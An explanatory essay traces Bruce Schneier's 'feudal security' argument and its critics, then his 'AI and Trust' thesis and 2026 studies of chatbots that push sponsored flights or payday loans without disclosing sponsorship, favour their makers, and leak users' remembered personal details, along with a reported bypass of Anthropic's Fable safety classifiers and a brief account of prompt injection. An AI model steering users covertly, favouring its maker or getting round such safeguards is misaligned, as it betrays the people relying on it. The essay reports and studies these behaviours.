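# Feudal Security and Dependence on AI Providers: Bruce Schneier's Argument

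## The 2012 argument: protection in exchange for control

Feudal security is an arrangement in which people give a technology company control over their data and devices and rely on it for protection. The security technologist Bruce Schneier described the idea in *When It Comes to Security, We're Back to Feudalism* (2012), an essay for Wired, and returned to it repeatedly in 2013. He drew on the familiar picture of medieval Europe, in which vassals swore allegiance to a lord who defended them. The lords in his comparison are companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook. Users are vassals when they benefit from a company's protection and serfs when they cannot leave. Schneier was writing about phones, webmail and e-readers, years before AI assistants were common.

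Schneier has written more than a dozen books and is a lecturer in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to Schneier on Security's *About Bruce Schneier*. He also sits on the board of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and is chief of security architecture at the company Inrupt.

### How users came to depend on vendors

In the older model, computer owners were responsible for their own security. They bought antivirus software and a firewall, configured the operating system and the network, installed updates, and took the blame when an attack succeeded. *You Have No Control Over Security on the Feudal Internet*, Schneier's June 2013 article for Harvard Business Review, calls this "kind of a crazy business model". People expect most products to be safe when they buy them, but in computing they put up with lousy products and then paid a second industry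 to make them safer.

Two changes broke this model. Manufacturers began selling devices that they still controlled after the sale, such as the iPhone, whose owners mostly could not install security software of their choice, and the Kindle, whose owners could not even decline an update. People also moved their mail, photos and documents from their own machines to services like Hotmail, Flickr and Google Docs. Someone who read webmail on an iPhone had very little left to secure, while someone who read it on an ordinary PC still had to look after the PC. Schneier thought ordinary computers were also moving towards more vendor control, and in October 2013 he named Windows 8 and Apple's Mountain Lion operating system as steps in that direction.

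The user gives up the power to decide which programs a device runs, when its software changes and where the data is stored. In return, the company backs up files, patches software and keeps malware out of its app store. It also provides conveniences that have little to do with security, such as reading mail from any computer or restoring a contact list after losing a phone. A person who keeps their mail, calendar, address book and photos with one company benefits more than a person who spreads them across several. Users also count on things the company may never have promised, for instance that it will not let governments spy on them illegally.

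Customers have almost no way to check how well a company guards their data. Schneier, a security professional, said that in 2013 he could not audit Gmail or Flickr, demand better protection for a confidential presentation, delete the cookies (small files that websites use to recognise a visitor) on his iPad, or make sure that a file was securely erased. He did not know what operating system Facebook ran. This inability to check is probably the most important step in the argument, because it explains why competition might not help much. A customer who cannot see how well two companies guard their data has little basis for choosing the safer one.

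Written terms of service give users little protection. In a December 2012 post, listed on his blog under *Entries Tagged "feudal security"*, Schneier quoted the terms of Prezi, a cloud-based presentation tool. Prezi claimed a perpetual and irrevocable licence to whatever its users uploaded, and Schneier read this as letting the company do anything it liked with any presentation, even start a competing business. His reading fits the clause on public presentations better than the one on private presentations, which let Prezi use them only to provide the service. His wider complaint, that nobody reads these agreements and the company can change them without warning, still holds.

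### Who gains and what can go wrong

Schneier thinks the trade is good for most people because companies like Google and Apple are better at security than the average user. He gave his own mother as an example in Marketplace's *How tech giants are like feudal lords and users are like serfs*, a radio interview from November 2012. Small and medium-sized firms benefit for the same reason, since they cannot afford security specialists. He gives no figures, so these claims rest on his expert judgement, though few security professionals would probably dispute them.

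Large organisations gain less from a provider's security skill because they already have security departments. They also have to satisfy regulations, which often require independent audits of how a supplier handles data. Large companies had outsourced payroll, tax preparation and legal work for decades, so they were used to trusting outsiders with critical work. But in 2012 the big providers did not let customers audit them, however large the customer.

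The first hazard on Schneier's list is that providers make mistakes. Shortly before his June 2013 essay, breaches at Twitter and LinkedIn affected the data of hundreds of thousands of people. This is the weakest objection to feudal security on the list, because Schneier himself thinks amateurs would make more mistakes if they managed their own security, although a provider's mistake affects many people at once.

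The remaining hazards come from the control itself. A company can treat a customer arbitrarily. Schneier's 2012 example was a Kindle owner whom Amazon shut out because of where that person lived. A company can also make leaving difficult. People who changed phone companies could keep their numbers, but people who left Facebook had no similar right to take their data with them. Marketplace reported that Facebook considered the data its own.

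Companies also put their own interests first. In late 2012 the photo-sharing service Instagram rewrote its terms to give itself more rights over users' photos, and it backed down only after users revolted. In Tripwire's *Bruce Schneier on Breaking Free from Feudal Security*, an interview at the 2013 RSA security conference, Schneier said, "It's not that these companies are evil," and explained that their interests differ from those of their users.

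Finally, a company that holds people's data can pass it to a government. In January 2013 privacy activists wrote to Skype, the internet calling service that Microsoft had bought, to ask who could listen in on calls and what user data it disclosed. The activists said both companies had refused to answer such questions. Schneier commented that users had no choice but to trust Microsoft, which had reasons both to be trustworthy and to betray them.

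Difficulty leaving makes the other problems on the list worse, because users who cannot leave have no leverage over a company that raises its prices or loosens its privacy policy. In the feudal analogy, these users are closer to serfs than to vassals. Schneier says medieval lords at least came to have duties as well as rights, and he wanted governments to impose similar duties on internet companies.

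### The quick, the strong and everyone else

Schneier's 2012 essay deals with two parties, the company and the user. *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, published in The Atlantic in October 2013, places them in a larger conflict between what he calls the quick and the strong. The quick are dissidents, grassroots movements, hackers and criminals, and the strong are governments and large corporations. New technology increases the power of both, but at different speeds. The quick adopt a new tool first because they have no bureaucracy to slow them down and often no scruples about the law. The strong adopt it later, but they have far more power for it to multiply. For example, Syrian dissidents used Facebook to organise, and the Syrian government then used it to work out whom to arrest.

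Schneier calls the delay between criminals adopting a new technology and police catching up a "security gap". When commerce moved onto the internet, criminals followed at once, and by his estimate the police took a decade to catch up. He expected the gap to widen as technology changed faster, and the public to become more fearful. If each criminal can do more damage, a society can tolerate fewer of them, and it will accept harsher measures from governments and companies even where those measures work badly.

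People with enough technical skill can live in the gap. They run their own mail servers, encrypt their messages and break copy protection, and Schneier compares them to Robin Hood. Most people can do none of this. They accept the default settings and the terms of service, and occasionally lose all their data. They cannot evade the strong or fend off the criminals among the quick. Schneier calls them peasants, and adds that peasants suffer when lords fight each other, whether the lords are Apple and Google competing for a market or the United States and China.

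The October essay explains why people need a lord, which the 2012 essay mostly took for granted. The wider the security gap, the more dangerous it is to go without a lord's protection, and the worse the terms a sensible person will accept to get it. The October essay also makes the lord look less reliable. By this time Edward Snowden had leaked documents on surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), and Schneier wrote that the agency was using Google, Facebook and Verizon to reach data it could not otherwise get. He declined to predict whether the quick or the strong would win in the end, but he did predict that the people in the middle would come under more pressure as the technology advanced.

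### Doctorow's fortress and Morillo's manor

In January 2021 the science fiction writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow took up Schneier's idea in a Locus magazine column, *Neofeudalism and the Digital Manor*. In his version, the lord is a warlord with a fortress, and bandits roam the land outside. The mercenaries on the parapets will fight off every attacker "except for their employers", as excerpted in Slashdot's *Are Google, Apple, Facebook, and Microsoft 'Digital Warlords'?* Google, for example, was changing its Chrome browser to block other companies' tracking but not its own.

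Doctorow is more pessimistic than Schneier about skilled users, and on his account far fewer people can do without a lord. He argues that even technologists who run their own services are no match for the bandits, because an attacker needs them to make only one mistake. The two accounts do not flatly contradict each other, since Schneier's Robin Hoods were mainly evading governments and corporations, which is a somewhat different task from keeping criminals out.

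The column also explains how governments come to use a company's power over its users. In 2017 Apple removed effective privacy tools from its Chinese app store on the Chinese government's orders. Because Apple had designed the iPhone so that owners could not install apps from elsewhere, the order was enough to take those tools away from everyone. Refusing would have put Apple's Chinese staff, sales and manufacturing at risk. Doctorow wrote in a summary of the column that once a company can decide what its users may do, powerful governments will demand that it use this power for them. Schneier had listed disclosure to governments as a hazard, while Doctorow treats both disclosure and censorship as predictable results of building the control at all.

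Doctorow's *Subprime gadgets* (March 2024) explains the technology behind this kind of control. With "remote attestation", a device sends an outside party a report on its own configuration that the owner cannot falsify. This helps security because the report can reveal that an intruder has tampered with the device, and a swindler cannot talk the owner into overriding it. For the same reason, the owner cannot override it on purpose. Doctorow writes that the fortress has become a prison, and his example is an app that Google pre-installed on some Pixel phones, which lets a lender restrict the phone remotely when a borrower misses payments.

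The Locus column also corrects the name, in a passage that Read Write Respond's *Neofeudalism and the Digital Manor* reproduces. The medievalist Stephen Morillo had written to Doctorow that "manorial security" would be more accurate. Feudalism meant granting land to aristocrats who promised soldiers in return. Under manorialism, an elite owned the property and everyone else worked on it, on terms that the local lord set. The correction seems right on this point, since Gmail users don't owe Google military service.

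The manor as Morillo describes it, though, is about property and work rather than protection, so the correction leaves out the subject of Schneier's argument. Schneier had partly anticipated the point in October 2013, when he described the relationship between lord and peasant as similar to that between lord and vassal, but with a much greater difference in power. Doctorow accepted the correction but kept using both names. In *Apple's manorial security* he wrote that the arrangement should really be called "digital manorialism", and in 2024 he was writing about "feudal security" again.

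### How much of this is feudal?

Morillo's objections to the word go beyond the letter to Doctorow. In *A "Feudal Mutation"?* (2003), an article in the Journal of World History, he argued that "feudalism" is not a useful term for analysing any part of world history. Eighteenth-century reformers coined it to attack the privileges of the French aristocracy, and later historians applied it to so many different societies that it stopped explaining much. Broadstreet's *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy* quotes a 2009 survey in which the historian Richard Abels found a growing consensus among medievalists for dropping the word even from textbooks.

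Schneier conceded part of this in advance, writing in 2012 that he was romanticising and that European history "was never this simple". His two main versions of that history also differ somewhat. In the 2012 version, the early bargains were improvised and the stronger party often broke them, but later ones gave both sides formal rights. In the June 2013 version, the bargain starts as a fair exchange, gets worse as lords realise that they hold all the power and peasants become serfs, and then improves again. He mentioned on his blog that he had written the second essay without rereading the first. None of this affects his description of phones and cloud services, which doesn't depend on medieval history. It matters more where he uses the Middle Ages as a precedent to suggest that states restrained the lords once and could do so again.

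The technology critic Evgeny Morozov raises a different kind of objection in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, published in New Left Review in 2022. He mainly criticizes economists and social theorists, in particular Cédric Durand, who hold that digital platforms are pushing the economy from capitalism towards something like feudalism. They argue that a firm like Google lives off rent, collecting income from the data and intellectual property it owns, as a landlord does, without producing much. Morozov answers that Google does produce search results, and that making them takes enormous investment. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.6 billion on research and development in 2017 and $27.5 billion in 2020. Amazon spent $42.7 billion in 2020 and employed more than a million people. Morozov concludes that Google is a regular capitalist firm, since idle landlords do not operate this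 way.

Most of the security argument holds despite this objection, because little of it depends on how the companies make their money. An ordinary capitalist firm can lock down a phone, refuse an audit and keep its customers' data, and Morozov grants that the digital giants "lock in their users". Schneier also attributes the hazards to companies' pursuit of profit, which is a capitalist motive.

Morozov also separates two meanings of feudalism. Marxists use the word for an economic system, and his investment figures concern that meaning. Most other historians use it for a political condition in which people live under arbitrary private power, subject to rules they had no part in making and with nowhere to appeal. The case of the Kindle customer whom Amazon cut off fits that description at least partly. Morozov thinks it is clearer to say that one feature of feudalism has returned than that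 feudalism itself has, and the 2012 essay mostly keeps to the narrower claim.

Two of Schneier's remarks hold up less well. In June 2013 he compared users to serfs toiling on the land and their personal information to the raw material for the lords' struggle over profits and power. Morozov thinks anyone who pictures platforms as living off their users misunderstands the business. He argues that Google's profits owe at least as much to paying nothing for the web pages it indexes, and that users have no part in that.

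The other is Schneier's statement in 2012 that government had "largely abdicated its role in cyberspace". Morozov complains that feudal language hides how much the American state did to build up Silicon Valley, including through military spending and surveillance contracts. Schneier had moved some way toward this view by October 2013, when he wrote of a "public/private surveillance partnership" between companies and governments.

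## Schneier's argument about AI and trust

Schneier argued in *AI and Trust*, a September 2023 talk at the Harvard Kennedy School, that people would mistake AI assistants such as ChatGPT for friends and that the companies behind them would profit from the mistake. A revised version, published in Communications of the ACM as *AI and Trust* (2025), keeps that argument and adds another about tampering. The word "feudal" appears in neither text. Any link to the 2012 essay rests on similarities between the arguments, and Schneier does not draw it himself.

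### Friends and services

Schneier's argument starts from two meanings of "trust". Interpersonal trust means relying on a person because of their character and one's relationship with them. Social trust means relying on strangers and services because laws and technology make their behaviour predictable. Someone who wants to get a package across town can ask a friend, whose reliability they know from experience, or pay the post office, where they may know nobody. Either will probably deliver the package, but only social trust can support a worldwide delivery company like FedEx.

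Schneier argued in his 2012 book *Liars and Outliers* that four things make people behave in a trustworthy way: morals, concern for reputation, laws and security technology. By 2023 he thought he had missed how differently they work. Morals and reputation operate between people who know each other, while laws and security technology let strangers deal with each other safely. The division is not quite that clear, because in his own example of social trust, Uber, drivers and passengers behave well partly because they compete for star ratings, which are a kind of reputation.

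Schneier thinks people make a category error, treating companies as friends when companies are services, because they use one word for both kinds of trust. Companies encourage this with mascots and social media accounts that have personalities. Schneier calls a service a double agent when it appears to work for its user while also secretly serving its corporate owner. His examples include Google results that lead with paid links and Amazon searches that return products whose sellers paid for their position. He expected AI assistants to be even worse double agents.

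### Conversation, intimacy and power

One reason is that chatbots converse. People tend to attribute a mind to anything that speaks their language, and to assume that a thing is the same inside as it looks on the surface. Nobody mistakes a government for a person, but a chatbot talks like a person even though a company built it, mostly in secret and for its own benefit. If it recommends an airline, the user can't tell whether the airline has the best deal or pays the company a kickback. Schneier points out that the human manner is a design choice, and that a company could make its assistant look more like a search engine.

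A personal AI assistant needs more information about its user than an email provider or a phone does, and Schneier expects people to keep one with them all day and use it as a therapist and life coach. The information that makes the assistant helpful would also make it better at manipulating its user.

Schneier added power to his list of reasons only in the 2025 version. The 2023 talk discusses it separately, and his shorter *AI and Trust*, which appeared in English and Korean, also gives only conversation and intimacy as reasons. Power is a different kind of reason from these two. Conversation and intimacy affect how well a user judges an assistant, while power concerns what the user can do after judging it.

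Schneier gives the example of the local police, whom people have to trust because there is no other police force in town. He then changes his wording and says that people have no choice but to "entrust" themselves to such bodies. Trusting a company means believing that it will behave reliably, and bad news can end that belief, but people can entrust themselves to a company without believing this. For example, a job applicant may be convinced that an employer's AI system is biased and still have to accept its decision.

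This passage comes closest to the serfs of the 2012 essay, but it matches only half of the feudal bargain, because *AI and Trust* presents the assistant mainly as a helper, not a protector. Schneier also asserts the lack of choice more than he argues for it, and he softened the claim from people having no choice in the 2023 version to having none "in many instances" in the 2025 version.

### Steering by owners, tampering by outsiders

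An assistant can fail its user even when its owner is honest. In the 2025 version, Schneier argues that somebody will nearly always have an interest in what an AI system produces, and so will try to hack it. He imagines an AI that advises on an international trade negotiation, where a foreign government might well want to corrupt the AI.

Such an attack damages integrity, the assurance that data and computation are correct, complete and not tampered with. Security specialists traditionally used the word for preventing unauthorised changes to data. Schneier widens it to include whether data was accurate when collected and stays accurate through every later use. Even an undo button counts as a simple integrity system. Putting small stickers on a road sign to fool a self-driving car is an integrity attack. So is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in the text an AI system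 reads, and the model cannot tell them from legitimate data. Schneier expects attackers to try to change an AI system's output first and to settle for eavesdropping or disruption if they fail. He predicts that integrity will be the key security problem of the next decade.

Users can't tell steering by the owner from tampering by an outsider, because both produce a biased answer with no sign of where the bias came from. Better security engineering might stop a hacker, but not an owner who introduced the bias on purpose. Schneier's definition covers both cases, and one of his examples of an integrity attack is a carmaker manipulating odometer readings.

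Prompt injection also complicates Doctorow's picture of a fortress with bandits outside, because the attack reaches users through the assistant they rely on, even if the assistant's owner is loyal to them.

### Do assistants favour sponsors?

The airline kickback was hypothetical in 2023. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested almost exactly that case in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They gave 23 language models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but did not require it to. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper one from another airline.

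Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. In a second test, the customer had already chosen a non-sponsoring airline. The researchers found no false statements about either flight, but when models suggested a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time on average. In a third test, a customer in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested the loans at most 1% of the time, and every other model in that test did so more than 60% of the time.

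These results show how models behave when an operator asks them to favour a sponsor. They are not evidence that any AI provider (a company that runs a model and gives or sells access to it) makes such a request.

A customer who suspects sponsored recommendations can first ask for a neutral comparison table. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on twelve models, ten of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters. Asking for the table first reduced the open-weight models' average rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. The researchers do not expect this to help with the payday loans, which two OpenAI models promoted in all 200 trials. They also found that these measurements are fragile. In their first attempt, the grading model had too little room to finish its reasoning, and the measured sponsored rate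 was 4.7%, where the original results implied about 65%.

Both of those studies used simulated customers, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 frequent e-book readers and let each choose a real book to keep. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Afterwards, they asked participants if they had noticed any steering and which books the system had promoted. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero for detection.

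| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

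Switching from search to chat made little difference unless the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. This only partly supports Schneier's worry about conversation. He predicted that a conversational interface would help an assistant hide its agenda, but participants detected steering by the persuasive chatbot more often than in the search results, where there was less to notice. Conversation seems to have strengthened the steering more than it hid it. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant.

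It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had tried to persuade kept the book about as often as the others. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions against equating a model's choice of product with the benefit a person gets from it. However, when Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups and barely changed in the search group.

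### Do assistants favour their makers?

An assistant might also favour its own maker without instruction from a sponsor. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more gently than other companies'. Finke and Casper found no evidence of this in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism towards the maker) to 1 (complete favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.15.

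One story was about Grok, xAI's assistant, looking up Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. When asked how a reader should change their dealings with xAI, Grok 4.3 answered that no changes were needed. Finke and Casper chose this as an extreme example, and they stress that users could not detect the overall pattern in normal use. They leave open whether the companies intended the pattern.

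In the experiments in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were "Kingo", an invented model supposedly trained by an invented company, "Ramp AI". The models then strongly preferred Ramp AI. Some loyalty may therefore arise without much intention, simply because a model has information about who made it, whereas the term "double agent" suggests that somebody gave an order.

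Other results are mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely it was that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area, by 2035. The question included a post, and the company tagged in it varied. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not raise their estimates when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower estimate when it tagged Google. These results do not refute Finke and Casper, because forecasting is a very different task from discussing a scandal.

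Favouritism may have its most practical effect on programmers. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested models on programming tasks that services from several companies could handle equally well. In one messaging task, every model wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's models, which wrote code for Amazon's. To account for some services being more popular, the researchers compared ten models that had ties to a service provider with three that had none. Six of the ten favoured the related provider by a statistically significant margin, of up to 18.8 percentage points. The gap reached 39.2 points when models worked as agents, building multi-file programs on their own. A programmer who accepts such code becomes more dependent on that provider, perhaps without having chosen it.

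### Advertising in ChatGPT

AI companies were quick to adopt advertising over the same period. Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) noted in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* that Perplexity, Microsoft, Google and Amazon already had advertising in their AI products when OpenAI announced in January that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT. By 21 October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI uses a custom language model to work out what a user wants over several turns of conversation, run an auction and place an ad.

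OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it labels ads and keeps them separate. The Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC quotes this principle and offers a cynic's reading, in which OpenAI leaves the answers alone and makes sure that they change people's behaviour anyway. If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT does not do what Wu and colleagues tested. A model still interprets the user's conversation for advertisers' benefit. This is a milder form of double service, and OpenAI discloses it.

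Outsiders have few ways to check such promises. *TourMart* (2026), a study of AI travel agents, found no published measure of whether a working assistant steers its customers against their interests. Companies typically compare how many bookings two versions of a message produce, and they count a booking as a success whether or not the customer got a good deal. By contrast, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced more tools for advertisers to measure what their ads achieve.

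### Personal details in the wrong place

An assistant's intimacy with its user carries a risk even if nobody is steering the assistant. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (August 2026), Schneier drew attention to CIMemories, a test of assistants that remember earlier conversations. The test uses invented user profiles with more than 100 personal details each, and gives models tasks for which some details are necessary and others inappropriate. A model passes if it shares only what the task requires.

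The leading models shared up to 69% of the details that they should have withheld. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times, because the model leaked different details each time. Telling models to respect privacy did not solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

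CIMemories measures an assistant's reliability rather than its loyalty, since revealing a medical condition in the wrong email does not benefit the assistant's owner. In his 2023 talk, Schneier listed inconsistency as a separate way that trust in AI can go wrong, and the result fits that category. This problem may also be easier to fix than a conflict of interest. Schneier's post cites a second paper in which training models on only 700 artificial examples substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure.

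### Would customers reward a loyal assistant?

Schneier's argument faces a good commercial reply. People pay for an assistant that serves them and can move to a rival if it doesn't, so a company that wants subscribers has reason to build a loyal one. Schneier and Sanders accept much of this. They wrote in January 2026 that trustworthiness can set a company apart from its competitors, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will have to build trust to keep people paying for premium versions. Results from Wu and colleagues also support the reply, since Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted payday loans under instructions that other models followed. Better behaviour is therefore possible, and a customer could look for it.

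Customers respond to things they can see. In the user survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 55 to 60% of paying chatbot users said they would change their behaviour after a 25% price rise. Steering is much harder to see. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbots tried to persuade people and there were no labels, fewer than a quarter of those people noticed any bias. All the chatbot groups were also more satisfied with the experience than the search group, so customer satisfaction would not have alerted a company to the steering.

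Competition therefore probably protects customers from high prices and plainly bad answers. It can protect them from hidden steering only if someone outside the company tests for it and publishes the results, as several of these researchers have begun to do. People who use free versions with ads have less bargaining power because advertisers pay for the service. Paying for a subscription would not necessarily stop an AI system from favouring its maker either, and a job applicant who faces an employer's AI system is not a subscriber and so cannot put pressure on the provider by cancelling.

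### Complaints about capitalism

In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, an August essay that first appeared in Tech Policy Press, Schneier and Sanders (2026) put most of the blame for AI's problems on the economic system around it. They class an assistant's mixing up facts as a technological problem, but who pays for its electricity and whether its developer takes content from publishers as questions about incentives. In their example, an AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire four colleagues. The technology is the same in both cases, and market incentives decide which one happens.

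Both had expressed this idea before. In his 2023 talk, Schneier cited the science fiction writer Ted Chiang's view that fears of AI are basically fears of capitalism. The Berkman Klein Center's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026) summarised an earlier essay in which Schneier and Sanders blamed capitalism for many of AI's harms. Schneier also told the TechSpective podcast that many of people's problems with AI are "capitalism problems".

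Their sorting is not always convincing. They class sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a technological problem. But they attribute it to developers choosing to please users instead of serving users' interests, which sounds like a commercial motive.

The August essay does not mention feudalism, and its view of the companies is close to that of Morozov, who argued that the digital giants are ordinary capitalist firms. The 2012 essay was about harm to users who depended on a company, while the four doctors who lose their jobs in the August essay may never have used the assistant. But the feudal diagnosis also covers a government that runs its citizens' assistants, which the capitalist one misses. Such a government could steer its citizens and cut them off as a company can, without seeking profit.

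## How dependence on an AI provider compares with the 2012 model

In 2012 anyone could get a lord's protection by opening an account. The nearest equivalent from an AI provider is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, launched in April 2026. Anthropic chooses whom the project protects. Schneier has written about Glasswing, and about the US government order that shut off two of Anthropic's models in June, without mentioning feudalism. Any comparison with his 2012 essay is therefore an inference from his arguments, although several other writers call dependence on AI companies feudal.

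### Protection for chosen organisations

Anthropic built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave it to organisations that maintain important software instead of releasing it to the public. The aim was to let them fix their flaws before attackers had similar tools. *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and charged partners $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

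In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of the new organisations work in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

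Anthropic restricted access mainly because it lacked safeguards strong enough to stop criminals from misusing such a model, and it knew of no other developer that had them. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, and some might release theirs without safeguards. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access eventually, far more than the 200 or so it had chosen.

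Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon were four of the five lords in Schneier's 2012 essay, but in Glasswing they receive protection. Ordinary people benefit indirectly. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, then fixed them. Firefox users are safer, but they have no dealings with Anthropic and gave it nothing in return, so the exchange of control for protection that Schneier described in 2012 is missing. An organisation outside the programme can't get the same protection by giving up control and has to wait until Anthropic picks it.

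Schneier was sceptical of Anthropic's motives for restricting Mythos. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, posted on Schneier on Security in May 2026, he wrote that the model was very expensive to run and that Anthropic didn't appear to have the resources for a general release. He said that restricting it made "a virtue out of necessity", and that hinting at its powers without proving them would help the company's valuation. He also pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, to be comparable, and that the company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models.

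If Schneier is right, organisations outside Glasswing could get much of the same help elsewhere, and nobody depends very heavily on Anthropic for it. Epoch AI, a research group, partly supports Schneier in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Defenders mostly need to find flaws, so those left out of Glasswing probably lost less than Anthropic's announcement implied.

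On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to its ordinary customers. It has the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and block anything that looks like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests too. It also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse.

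This resembles Apple's control over which apps an iPhone can run, except that Apple protects the phone's owner from malware, while Fable's classifiers mainly protect other people from what the user might do. Each user presumably gains something from the limits on all the others, but the trade is worse than the one Schneier recommended to his mother, because the user gives up control and data largely to protect strangers.

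### The order of 12 June

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not give specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone while keeping its other models available.

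The trigger was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon was itself a Glasswing partner and sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that Fable had done nothing exceptional. This is compatible with its earlier justification for Glasswing, which stressed how exceptional Mythos was, because the Amazon technique reached only routine abilities.

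Mythos 5 returned for some US organisations on 26 June and Fable 5 for everyone on 1 July, though customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it slightly later. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, computing power for testing, and staff to work alongside the testers. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

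In Schneier's 2012 example of arbitrary treatment, Amazon cut off a Kindle owner. In June 2026, a government overruled Anthropic, and the company's customers lost access to Fable as a side effect. Anthropic's control over Fable gave the government one place to apply pressure, as in Doctorow's example of Apple's Chinese app store, and Anthropic could switch Fable off worldwide within hours of receiving a letter.

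Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent and fair legal process. In *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Constellation Research considered the lack of a set approval process the most important lesson of the affair. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Feudalism in Morozov's political sense, life under arbitrary private power, describes the AI companies' position that month at least as well as their users', except that the power over the companies was public.

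Schneier opposed the order because he thought it wouldn't work. In Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves* (2026), he estimated that other leading models were no more than a few months behind and open-source models less than a year, so a ban could only cause a short delay. He also criticized the companies, which keep their safety trade-offs secret and "tell us we have to trust them". He had complained about audits in 2012, and he now added that nobody has a technical way to verify the integrity of an AI system, so even a provider that welcomed auditors could not fully prove that its model was sound.

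#### A hypothetical firm

A hypothetical firm that earns $10,000 a day from a service that works only with Fable 5 would lose up to $190,000 in revenue during the 19 days from 12 June to 1 July. The real loss would be somewhat smaller, because the firm would pay no usage fees while the model was off and some customers would come back later.

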